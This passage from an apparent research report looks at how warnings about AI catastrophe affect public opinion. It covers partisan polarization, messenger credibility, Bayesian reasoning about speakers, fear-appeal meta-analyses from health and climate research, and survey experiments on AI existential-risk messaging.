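Researchers at the University of Zurich looked for this kind of displacement among the public in a survey experiment and didn't find it. The 2026 midterms point the same way. Extinction warnings filled the news in September, but voters still cared about land, water and electricity in November, when they went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by Gage's count. Neither finding settles whether extinction takes up space in newsrooms or time in committee hearings, which is the more plausible form of the complaint.

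### One party's cause

Campaigners who fear that AI safety will become one party's cause usually point to climate change. Its activists had a universal message about saving the planet for everyone's children, and the issue still became partisan. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay from the online AI safety community, gives two main reasons. Carbon taxes and drilling limits threatened particular industries, which spent decades and billions of dollars presenting climate as a left-wing hobby. The remedies also resembled things the left already wanted, such as regulation and international coordination.

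Activists then made it worse by taking positions on many other subjects. Skeptical Republicans concluded that climate policy was tied to everything else they disliked. The essay compares this to an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit Earth and then keeps tweeting about zoning reform.

This is a particular problem for famous messengers because most of them are already known for something else. When Bernie Sanders warns about AI, many Republicans will hear a socialist who wants to control companies. According to the essay, AI safety is already starting to look left-wing, and opponents will actively try to break bipartisan support for it.

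The reaction to Coxon fits that description, even though he was not a party figure. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. People on the right circulated a thread that, according to Marcus, cast Coxon as a Democratic operative without real evidence. Trump then accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped it with climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Within a week, leaders of the two parties had taken opposite sides, with Vice President Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backing Trump and Democrats calling on Congress to act (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*).

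But Trump was mainly answering Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, and none of them is a Democratic politician. His administration had opposed AI regulation long before September. Opponents can therefore attach a party label to a warning no matter who gives it, so choosing a neutral speaker protects it less than it seems to.

A polarizing figure can also help. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, a 2025 essay, the policy writer Anton Leicht warns that a popular movement would give opponents ammunition, because they could blame every AI safety group for the movement's worst moments. Yet he credits Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn with channeling public anger against a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to strike in 2025. He thinks their effort worked because the anger looked spontaneous, and that money from AI safety donors would have undermined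 it.

The most direct reply to the fear of capture is *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), which argues that a partisan champion doesn't damage an issue that is already popular. When Sanders came out against Flock's surveillance cameras, many right-wing users shared his post with comments like "Bernie sucks, but this is based", meaning they admired the position. Trump retreated on tariffs under fierce partisan criticism because the policy itself was unpopular.

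These are hand-picked cases, and AI oversight only partly meets the condition. Fear of AI is widespread, but respondents to the Politico poll disagreed about whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead, and he told them that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. Altman took account of this objection in September when he asked Washington for help with "international coordination", so that a slowdown would not apply only to American companies.

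## The case that the speaker and the proposed remedy matter more than the drama

Evan Hubinger vouched for Jacob Coxon's warning, while David Sacks suggested it was part of a "psyop". Both men read the same warning, so its drama can't explain why they reacted so differently.

On one view, a dramatic warning can help or hurt depending on whether listeners trust the speaker, whether they hear of a remedy they think would work, and how much their opinions can still change. The experiments behind this view go back to 1951, though nearly all concern subjects other than AI.

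### Trust in the speaker

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) had students in a Yale history course read short articles on four disputed questions. One was whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Like the question of whether AI could escape human control, it concerned a new technology that ordinary readers couldn't judge. Some students read an article attributed to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, and others read the same article attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. About 94% of the class rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1% for *Pravda*.

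The submarine article moved a net 36% of its readers toward its conclusion when it was attributed to Oppenheimer, and none when it was attributed to *Pravda*. Across all four topics, the net shift was 23% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Both groups did about equally well on a quiz about the facts in the articles, so the readers who saw *Pravda*'s name had understood the argument but didn't believe it.

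Four weeks later the trusted sources had lost their advantage, with a net 12% of people persuaded by them and 14% by distrusted sources. Hovland and Weiss thought that people go on remembering a claim after they stop connecting it with its source, which psychologists call the *sleeper effect*. If AI warnings worked this way, a Democrat who dislikes Elon Musk would eventually remember his warning about the demon without connecting it with him. But Hovland and Weiss didn't expect the effect when a speaker and a position are so closely linked that one reminds people of the other, and many people may already link AI doom to Musk.

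The study's main analysis used only 61 students, and every article carried a name that most of the class either trusted or distrusted. Without a neutral version for comparison, we can't tell whether Oppenheimer's name made students more likely to believe an article or *Pravda*'s made them less likely to. If famous names mostly reduce belief, a campaign's best messenger is someone its audience has no opinion about.

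The speaker also matters more to some listeners than to others. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 54 data sets from experiments that measured opinions at least twice after a message. Credibility mattered most to people who had no opinion and no good way to form one from the message, but its effect on them faded fast. When Musk gave his demon warning in 2014, few people had thought about AI, and his name may have accounted for much of the warning's effect. By September 2026 most respondents to the Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, and people who already hold a view have less need to take one from a famous person.

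Chaiken (1980) found that listeners with a stake in a subject responded to the number of arguments, not to how likable the speaker was. This suggests that legislators would respond better to briefings, and casual viewers to celebrities.

An attack on the speaker's motives can weaken a message without cancelling it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic claim that they believed and most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants had first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party, and had seen a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party. The conversation still changed their minds, but by 28% less than for people who had read nothing. The participants who had read about the bias also wrote more and argued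 back more. A chatbot isn't a celebrity, but the experiment suggests that calling a warning a partisan hoax would make it less persuasive, though not wholly ineffective.

### Speakers who argue against themselves

Since the 1970s, psychologists have argued that listeners consider why a speaker takes a position. They expect people to say what suits them, so when someone argues against their own interest, listeners tend to trust that person more and think the claim more likely to be true. This would explain why Coxon's resignation made him harder to dismiss.

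The same reasoning applies to people who contradict their own side. Ted Cruz has attacked AI regulation, so when he repeats Musk's odds of human extinction, Republicans should take the figure more seriously than if Bernie Sanders had repeated it. Such speakers can lose this advantage quickly, though, as Cruz would if Republicans decided he had switched sides.

How listeners interpret a warning depends on what they think the speaker's interest is. The same warning from Altman can sound like an admission against his own interest to one listener and like advertising to another.

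### Why two reasonable listeners can disagree

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how far such readings can make people's views diverge. Suppose a listener gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance, then hears a scientist warn about it. She thinks this scientist would speak up 60% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't.

In 100 situations like hers, the danger would be real in 20, and the scientist would warn in 12 of those. The scientist would also warn in 8 of the 80 where the danger isn't real. The danger is real in 12 of the 20 situations with a warning, so hearing one raises her estimate from 20% to 60%.

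A second listener also starts at 20% but thinks the speaker is a promoter, who would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. In 100 such situations, the speaker warns 18 times when the danger is real and 48 times when it isn't. Only 18 of the 66 warnings are true, so the listener's estimate rises to about 27%.

| What the listener takes the speaker for | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Belief after the warning |
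|---|---|---|---|
| A careful scientist | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| A promoter | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| An insider with much to lose | 30% | 3% | 71% |

The first two listeners heard the same sentence and reasoned correctly, but they ended 33 points apart because they disagreed about why people like this speaker give warnings. A more dramatic sentence wouldn't bring them closer unless it also changed that judgment. It might push them further apart if he takes vivid language as a sign of salesmanship and she takes it as a sign of fear.

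The last row describes a speaker who argues against self-interest. Such a person usually keeps quiet even when the danger is real, but almost never warns when it isn't. The second fact matters more because listeners respond to the ratio between the chance of a warning when the danger is real and the chance when it isn't. A speaker who would give the same warning in either case has a ratio of one and persuades nobody, which is a problem for anyone who has repeated a prediction every year for a decade.

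More speakers add evidence only if they make up their minds independently. A second careful scientist who did so would raise the first listener's estimate from 60% to 90%, but one who signed a statement because the first did would add nothing. This is a problem for campaigners who want famous warnings to make it easier for others to speak up. The more people speak up because others have, the less a listener who knows this learns from each new warning.

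### From belief to support for a rule

A listener who believes in the danger may still see no point in a law against it. Suppose the first listener, who now puts the risk of catastrophe at 60%, has also read that there is no way to stop AI, and thinks a proposed law would remove only a fiftieth of the risk. She would expect the law to lower the risk by 1.2 percentage points. The second listener puts the risk at only 27%, but he thinks mandatory testing would remove a third of it, or 9 points. He has over seven times as much reason to support a rule, even though he is less than half as worried.

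These numbers are invented, but they show how a frightening message can raise perceived risk and do little for AI oversight. Some listeners may think a rule would make things worse. Trump's voters, for example, might expect it to hand the lead to China. A promise to bind other countries too could persuade them more than another estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Researchers have tested the effect of adding a remedy mainly in messages about health and climate.

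### Small movements in the same direction

The political scientist Alexander Coppock has the best evidence against the idea that arguments drive opponents away. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) reports more than twenty survey experiments on subjects such as gun control, immigration and the minimum wage. When groups that disagreed strongly saw the same facts and arguments, their views moved in the same direction by roughly similar amounts, and none of the experiments found backlash. The typical shift was about five percentage points, and between a third and a half of it remained ten days later.

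In one of them, Coppock and two colleagues gave 860 paid online workers and 518 policy professionals a newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, argued for a flat income tax. They then asked everyone to rate a flat tax from 1 to 7. Among the online workers, ratings rose by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. The policy professionals moved about half as far, and again both parties moved toward Paul's position.

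The first of those results is only loosely parallel. Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats, so the article gained support in both parties but widened the gap between them. John Sides asks whether movement this uneven should count as parallel in *Conversation Among Critics*, a discussion of the book by five political scientists in Coppock (2023). Diana Mutz adds that groups moving in parallel never reach agreement, which matters if a bill needs votes from both parties.

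These shifts are also far smaller than those in the Bayesian example. To move from 20% to 25%, a listener only has to think the speaker is a third more likely to give the warning if the danger is real than if it isn't. Most real messages are probably weak evidence of this kind and come from speakers whose views the audience could have guessed.

Coppock's findings also suggest that a message can persuade people even when it angers them. Coppock (2019), an earlier draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, imagines a progressive whose uncle lectures the family about immigration at Thanksgiving. The lecture makes her like her uncle far less, but also makes her slightly more willing to spend money on border security. Mockery of a celebrity's warning may likewise be evidence that people dislike the messenger, but it may reveal little about whether they now favor safety testing.

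In the same story, though, her support for a border wall falls, because she now associates it with people like her uncle. Coppock calls this a group cue, a source cue that shows which groups support what, and he leaves such cues out of his claim. Sides and another critic, Eunji Kim, doubt that much political communication arrives without them. Warnings from polarizing figures certainly carry them. During the pandemic, for instance, Trump's endorsement of a vaccine pushed Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. Coppock's results are therefore reassuring about the content of a catastrophe message, but they don't show what happens when Musk or Sanders delivers it.

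How far a message can move people also depends on how many already agree. In *Endorsements vs. information*, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) asked Americans about mask rules in June and September 2021. Some respondents saw the label "Following CDC recommendations" beside the rule then favored by the CDC, the national public health agency. In June, only 24% supported that rule without the label, and the label added 6 points. In September, a stricter rule already had 68% support, and the label added 1.5 points. The label moved both parties equally each time. The comparison is loose, since the rules differed and a new variant had spread. Still, it suggests that a warning can shift opinion less on whether AI is dangerous, which most people already believe, than on a particular law that few have heard of.

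### Whether this view predicts anything

One weakness of the conditional view is that it can explain any result after the fact. Its proponents could have attributed a jump in support for AI oversight after Coxon's posts to trust in an insider who had quit, and a fall to people taking him for a Democratic operative. The Bayesian version has the same weakness. Under Bayes' rule, a listener who thinks Musk warns 40% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't will lower their estimate of the chance that it is real from 20% to about 14% after hearing him warn. Coppock accepts that measuring people's beliefs before and after a message can't refute a theory this flexible.

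He also points to a stricter version, which assumes that nobody thinks a warning is more likely when there is no danger than when there is. In that case, no group should ever become less convinced of the danger after hearing a warning, and a single solid case of backlash would refute this version.

Researchers can also measure trust in a speaker beforehand and use it to predict a warning's effect. In 2012 Michael Frank and Noah Goodman divided the players of a language game into three groups. One group gave its starting beliefs, another said what a speaker would say in each situation, and the third said what it concluded from the speaker's words. Bayes' rule, applied to the first two groups' answers, closely predicted the third group's. An experimenter could do the same with AI warnings by asking one group how often Hinton or Musk would warn if the danger were real and if it weren't, then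 using the answers to predict how much a warning would change another group's beliefs.

The conditional view makes testable predictions. The speaker's name should matter most to people who have no opinion about AI, and should matter less after a few weeks. Listeners' ratings of a speaker's motives should be a better predictor of opinion change than the vividness of the words. A warning from someone they expected to stay silent should change their minds more than one from a regular campaigner. The most damaging result would be an experiment that varied the wording and the speaker separately and found that lurid wording helped, or hurt, by about the same amount whoever delivered it, because drama would then have an effect of its own.

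## What research on frightening messages shows about health and climate

Since the 1950s, researchers have tested, mostly with health warnings, whether drama has an effect of its own. They have shown volunteers frightening messages about tooth decay, tetanus, smoking and car crashes, then checked whether the volunteers changed their views, plans or habits. Climate researchers have run similar tests, which are a closer comparison to AI because much of the remedy for climate change depends on law.

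### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

The *extended parallel process model*, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992, is one of the most widely used theories in this field. It describes two judgments that people make one after the other.

People first judge how bad a threat would be (its severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (their susceptibility). If the danger seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. Someone who thinks AI takeovers happen only in films will ignore a warning about one, however lurid.

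If the threat seems both serious and close, people become afraid and consider whether the remedy works (*response efficacy*) and whether they could carry it out (*self-efficacy*). A smoker may be sure that quitting prevents cancer but believe he can't quit.

Frightened people who believe that a remedy works and that they can carry it out try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Those who doubt either point try to control their fear instead, and may avoid the subject, deny the threat or turn on whoever raised it. Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described such reactions in 1953. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, these included losing interest, playing down the threat and becoming aggressive toward the communicator.

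On this theory, some of the people who mocked Jacob Coxon after his resignation could have been frightened. But people who didn't believe him would have mocked him too, so the mockery alone can't confirm the theory.

The theory also implies that whether extra fear helps or hurts depends on the remedy. The worst message would be a terrifying one that offers no remedy, such as the "No way to stop it" headline about Elon Musk's 2026 warning.

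### How far frightening messages move people

Experiments use different questionnaires, so researchers convert each result to an *effect size*, written *d*. They take the average score of people who saw the message, subtract the average score of people who didn't, and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. A *meta-analysis* then averages the effect sizes from many experiments.

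*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones. Strong appeals changed behavior most when combined with a convincing remedy and produced the most defensive reactions when combined with a weak one. Telling people that the remedy worked had an effect of 0.28 on attitudes across 11 studies, 0.34 on intentions across 24, and 0.26 on behavior across 12.

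The largest meta-analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), covers 248 separate samples with 27,372 people. It found that frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behavior combined. With an effect of that size, if half of the people who hadn't seen a message agreed with its advice, about 61% of those who had seen it would agree.

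That 11-point gain is about twice the typical shift in Alexander Coppock's political experiments, but it probably overstates what a campaign aimed at voters would achieve. University students made up 145 of the samples, and their average effect was 0.34. The 45 samples from the general population averaged 0.14, which would raise agreement from 50% to only about 56%. The margins of error for the two groups overlap, so part of the gap could be due to chance. The average sample was also two-thirds female, and samples with more women responded more strongly.

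The messages frightened people much more than they persuaded them. In the 71 samples where researchers asked participants how afraid they felt, the messages raised fear by 1.00 but shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior by only 0.30.

Beyond a certain point, making a message more frightening had no clear effect. Twenty-one samples included both a moderately frightening message and a very frightening one, and the average difference in effect between them was −0.05. This is the closest the health research comes to comparing Musk's demon warning with the dry 2023 sentence on extinction, and it suggests that the demon warning neither helps nor hurts much. But the margin of error is about 0.29 in either direction, so a real gain or loss is still possible.

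Messages that stressed only how bad the outcome would be changed attitudes and intentions, but had no clear effect on behavior. Messages that also told people they were personally at risk changed all three. Some warnings about AI make the risk more personal than others. Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade" gave listeners a reason to think about their own lives, while a call to make extinction "a global priority" made the danger seem distant.

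Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.43 when they included efficacy information (what people can do about the threat) and 0.21 when they didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, and even those without efficacy information usually helped a little.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and found that frightening messages had an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behavior. The effect was 0.35 when the message said the remedy worked and 0.18 when it didn't mention whether the remedy worked. Telling people that they were able to carry out the remedy made no difference. By this evidence, a warning about tetanus should state that the vaccine prevents it, but gains nothing by adding that getting vaccinated is easy.

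Those figures compare messages from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. In 19 comparisons, however, the same experimenters gave some people a frightening message with efficacy information and others one that left it out or cast doubt on the remedy. The efficacy information had an effect of 0.79, enough to raise agreement from 50% to almost 79%. These comparisons included only 2,166 people, but they are the best evidence in this literature that campaigners should focus on the remedy.

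One result doesn't fit the theory. In 17 comparisons, the frightening message also warned that the remedy might fail, for example that people can catch HIV even while using a condom. These messages still had a positive effect of 0.23. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that experimenters may have made their frightening messages more persuasive in other ways. Whatever the reason, hopeless messages seem to miss a chance to persuade people more often than they do harm.

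### Why critics read the same studies differently

The Dutch psychologists Peters, Ruiter and Kok think this picture is much too optimistic. For *Threatening communication* (2013), they went back to the experiments in earlier meta-analyses, added some others, and kept only those that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured what people did afterward. They reasoned that an experiment that gives every participant the same remedy can't show what fear does without one. Only six studies qualified, and in those a threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high.

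Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) concluded that frightening people changes their behavior only in "specific, rare circumstances", and that people who doubt they can cope react defensively.

| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Outcomes counted | Effect of fear with efficacy information | Effect of fear without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples | Attitudes, intentions, behavior | 0.43 | 0.21 |
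| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons | Intentions, behavior | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies | Behavior | 0.31 | No effect |

The two camps nearly agree about frightening messages that come with a good remedy. They disagree about messages without one, in large part over what counts as success. The effect in the last column shrinks as the outcomes get harder to change, from opinions to plans to actions.

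*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* has the same weakness. The 54 articles it reviewed generally reported that fear improved attitudes and intentions, but only one measured vaccination itself. In that study, people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal were no more likely to get a tetanus shot than people who saw one without.

The critics' standard is so strict that it leaves only six studies, too few to settle much. Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour*, summarizes their case as resting on the lack of convincing experiments in which fear worked on people with low self-efficacy, and on smokers' low confidence that they can quit. A lack of good experiments doesn't show that fear fails, let alone that it backfires. Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings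 increase quitting*, replied that frightening pictures on cigarette packs do reduce smoking, even though the critics expect smokers to become defensive.

Individual experiments can support either side. Tannenbaum and colleagues list a 2009 experiment by Wong and Cappella in which a threat alone had almost no effect on people's intentions (−0.01), while a threat with efficacy information had an effect of 0.81. They also list a 1987 experiment on exercise by Wurtele and Maddux in which the threat had its largest effect (1.42) without efficacy information. Each of the 1987 experiment's four comparisons had only 40 people, so the estimates were bound to be imprecise.

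Another source of disagreement is that people often already know the remedy a message leaves out. People who watch a crash film that doesn't mention seat belts already know to wear one. Many "fear only" messages in the health research probably worked because the audience already knew the remedy. Few people could think of one for AI, since most have never heard of mandatory testing or licensing. The critics' more pessimistic estimate may therefore fit AI better than the larger meta-analyses do.

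Attitude change is a more generous measure of a message's success than behavior change, but it is partly the right one for AI campaigners, because support for a law is an attitude that polls can measure. Writing to a legislator is behavior, however, and there is little evidence that frightening messages change behavior when they offer no remedy.

### Doom and gloom in 63 countries

Climate change resembles AI catastrophe more closely than tooth decay does, because one person can do little about it and governments control much of the remedy. Fear seems to have less effect here. In Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis, the 11 comparisons on the environment had an average effect of only 0.06, enough to raise agreement from 50% to about 52%. But Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found an effect of 0.24 for messages about the environment and society.

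The best single test is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024). In 2022 and 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. One intervention used what the researchers call "doom and gloom" messaging about the consequences of climate change. Others had people write a letter to a child of the next generation or read about the scientific consensus.

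Afterward everyone rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. They could then do a tedious task, searching up to eight pages of numbers for a particular pattern, and the researchers paid for one tree per page.

The doom message was the best of the 11 at getting people to share, with 12.1% more willing to do so than in the control group. It even made people who doubted climate change more willing to share. Participants agreed to share a tip that cutting meat and dairy from two meals a day could reduce food-related emissions by 60%, rather than the doom message itself.

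The same message made people plant fewer trees. One explanation is that people may have run out of patience, since the interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the reductions remained, and five interventions now increased planting, though the doom message wasn't one of them. The researchers suggest that stressing terrible consequences may make planting a single tree seem pointless, which is close to what Witte's theory predicts when people doubt the remedy.

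The doom message did not detectably reduce support for climate policies on average, but it did among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate, up to about 65 on a scale of 100. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found no such backlash under any of the conditions they tested. The evidence for backlash is less solid than the other results because the researchers had to estimate each person's starting belief instead of measuring it.

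If the climate result applies to AI, a catastrophe message would be riskiest with people who aren't yet convinced. Average belief in climate change across the 63 countries was about 86 out of 100, so skeptics were a small part of the audience. Skeptics may be more common for AI, since more than a third of respondents to the September 2026 Politico poll didn't say they saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

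None of the interventions changed policy support much. The most effective, the letter to a child, raised it by 2.6 points on the 100-point scale. In a related study, academics and members of the public tried to predict the American results, and neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting. Campaigners should probably be less confident that fear will mobilize people or paralyze them.

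Making a shared problem personal doesn't reliably work either. A separate comparison of climate interventions, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that telling people their carbon footprint did not change their behavior, although environmental agencies widely promote this.

### Reminders of death

Terror management theory, which Trippenbach and colleagues used to explain why extinction warnings fail, distinguishes between early and late reactions to a reminder of death. At first, people dispute the information so that they can stop thinking about death. Later, they protect their self-esteem and pursue long-term goals, such as a healthier life. A warning that mentions death should therefore be less effective at first than it is later.

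Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this with the 89 samples whose messages mentioned death. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, those messages had an effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that didn't mention death. More than two weeks later, the effects were 0.35 and 0.46, respectively. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that the theory's prediction had failed because the margins of error overlapped.

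That verdict looks too harsh for the same-day results. The two margins of error overlap only slightly, and two averages can differ by more than chance would normally produce even when their margins overlap. The gap between the two same-day averages is 0.18, with a margin of error of about 0.15. Messages that mentioned death probably did work less well on the same day, perhaps because of their subject matter, since a warning about smoking is more likely to mention death than one about flossing.

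The theory also predicts that people reminded of death will cling to whatever makes them feel good about themselves, so a warning that mentions death and asks them to give up such a thing, such as tanning, should do badly. Warnings of this kind had an average effect of −0.11, compared with 0.48 for similar warnings that didn't mention death. But the 0.48 comes from only six samples, and both margins of error are very wide.

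This evidence is not enough to support Trippenbach and colleagues' argument. Messages that mentioned death still persuaded people on the day they saw them, though only about half as well as other messages. If the reaction fades, an experiment that measures views on AI policy a minute after an extinction warning could underestimate the warning's eventual effect. Researchers measured the effect of a death message after the first day in only 19 samples, so the fading is a guess.

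People may avoid warnings for a more ordinary reason, information overload. Liu and Chen combined 52 articles on why people avoid information about risks. People who felt more overloaded by information tended to avoid it more (a correlation of 0.30), while those with more belief in their ability to cope avoided it only slightly less (−0.11). (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) These figures don't prove that overload causes avoidance. But they suggest that in the week when one AI insider after another said that everyone might die, the number of warnings could have put people off more than the mention of death did.

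### From a tetanus shot to a law on AI

The finding that applies best to AI is that people need to hear that the remedy works. It held in both the larger meta-analyses and the critics' six studies, and it doesn't depend on the danger being medical. But the gain for AI is likely to be smaller than 0.79. Health officials warning about tetanus can point to a vaccine with a long record. No law has yet prevented an AI catastrophe, so telling voters that mandatory testing would work is a forecast that opponents can dispute.

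The health research also dealt mostly with remedies that people could carry out themselves. A tetanus shot protects the person who gets it whatever others do, but a voter who supports an AI bill gets nothing unless millions of others and a legislature agree. Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that self-efficacy information adds nothing may not apply to AI policy, because people rarely doubt that they can walk into a clinic but may well doubt that a letter to a senator makes any difference.

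Fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 when they recommended something people must keep doing, such as exercising. This result favors campaigns that ask for a single act, such as signing a petition or voting in a referendum, over those that ask people to keep AI near the top of their concerns until a bill passes, which is more like exercising.

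Health messages also face less political opposition than warnings about climate or AI. Climate policy divides Americans by party, and President Trump calls AI catastrophe a hoax. Most participants in these experiments read a warning and answered questions without hearing anyone reply to it, so the estimates are best read as the effect of a warning before its opponents respond.

Studies of fear appeals also offer almost no evidence about famous messengers. Tannenbaum and colleagues expected the source of a fear appeal to affect how well it works, but found too little research on the question to include it in their analysis. The studies support putting a remedy in a warning, but they don't show whether Geoffrey Hinton or Matt Damon should deliver it.

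## What experiments on AI catastrophe messages found

Experiments on warnings about AI are fewer and smaller than the health studies. Several come from groups that want the public to worry, and most measured opinions within minutes of the message. They generally found that a warning of catastrophe makes people rate the danger somewhat higher. Results differ on whether the extra worry increases support for rules or willingness to act, which matters more for policy.

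### How much worry a warning adds

Some of the earliest tests date from 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of threats to human survival, found that more than 90% of people didn't mention AI when they listed three likely causes of human extinction. Its *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century, then read an article or watched a video about the danger and estimated it again. The average rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

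Two of the videos, a clip billed as Elon Musk's "LAST WARNING" and a CNN report on Stephen Hawking, had famous messengers. Nobody saw the same warnings from an unknown speaker, so the surveys can't show what effect the messengers' fame had.

They also had no control group. Someone who answers a question, watches an alarming video and then answers the question again can guess what the researchers hope to hear. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, shows how much this can matter. In 2024, about 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. Ten arguments gave reasons to fear AI. The other had the same alarming introduction but said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

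The music argument raised estimates more than two of the ten real arguments did, and readers found only two of the real ones more compelling. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 points. People who answered with a slider moved more in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice.

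Those results are a reason to be cautious about a more striking figure from Harvard. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience before and after a talk in March 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

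The median makes the change look larger than it was. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 attendees gave the same answer both times.

The audience was also self-selected, since few people would attend a talk about a book with that title unless the subject already interested them. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. Agreement with the same statement was 70% in a 2023 poll of American voters, 59% in the survey behind Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, and about 40% among Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The event is therefore weak evidence about people who would never attend one.

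Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the argument rather than from answering in a room with the speaker. Soares also co-authored the paper about his talk.

The most useful result is that newcomers raised their estimates more often than experts did. Of the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Both groups are tiny, but the pattern fits the older finding that messages influence people most when they don't yet have an opinion.

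The most reliable estimate comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Two took place in the United States, and one was split between the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting data so that they couldn't choose one afterward to fit the results.

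Researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophe, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or no headlines. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, but this result is less certain. After correction for the number of tests, chance alone would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time. Headlines are brief, so a documentary or a long interview might have a larger effect.

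### Crowding out

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments mainly to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. If it does, people who read the catastrophe headlines should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

In the first experiment, people who read the catastrophe headlines rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points on the five-point scale. The only real hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where the headlines lowered people's rating of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, narrowly missing statistical significance. The third and largest experiment repeated the question and found a small rise that could easily have been due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

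In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. They expected a catastrophe, if it happened, to be about as serious as the present harms, which is strange if a catastrophe means extinction. Perhaps they used the scale loosely or pictured something milder.

Ratings can't fully settle whether discussing long-term AI risks takes attention away from present ones, because a respondent can give both a high score, while newsrooms and committees have to choose between them. Emma Hoes made only a modest claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

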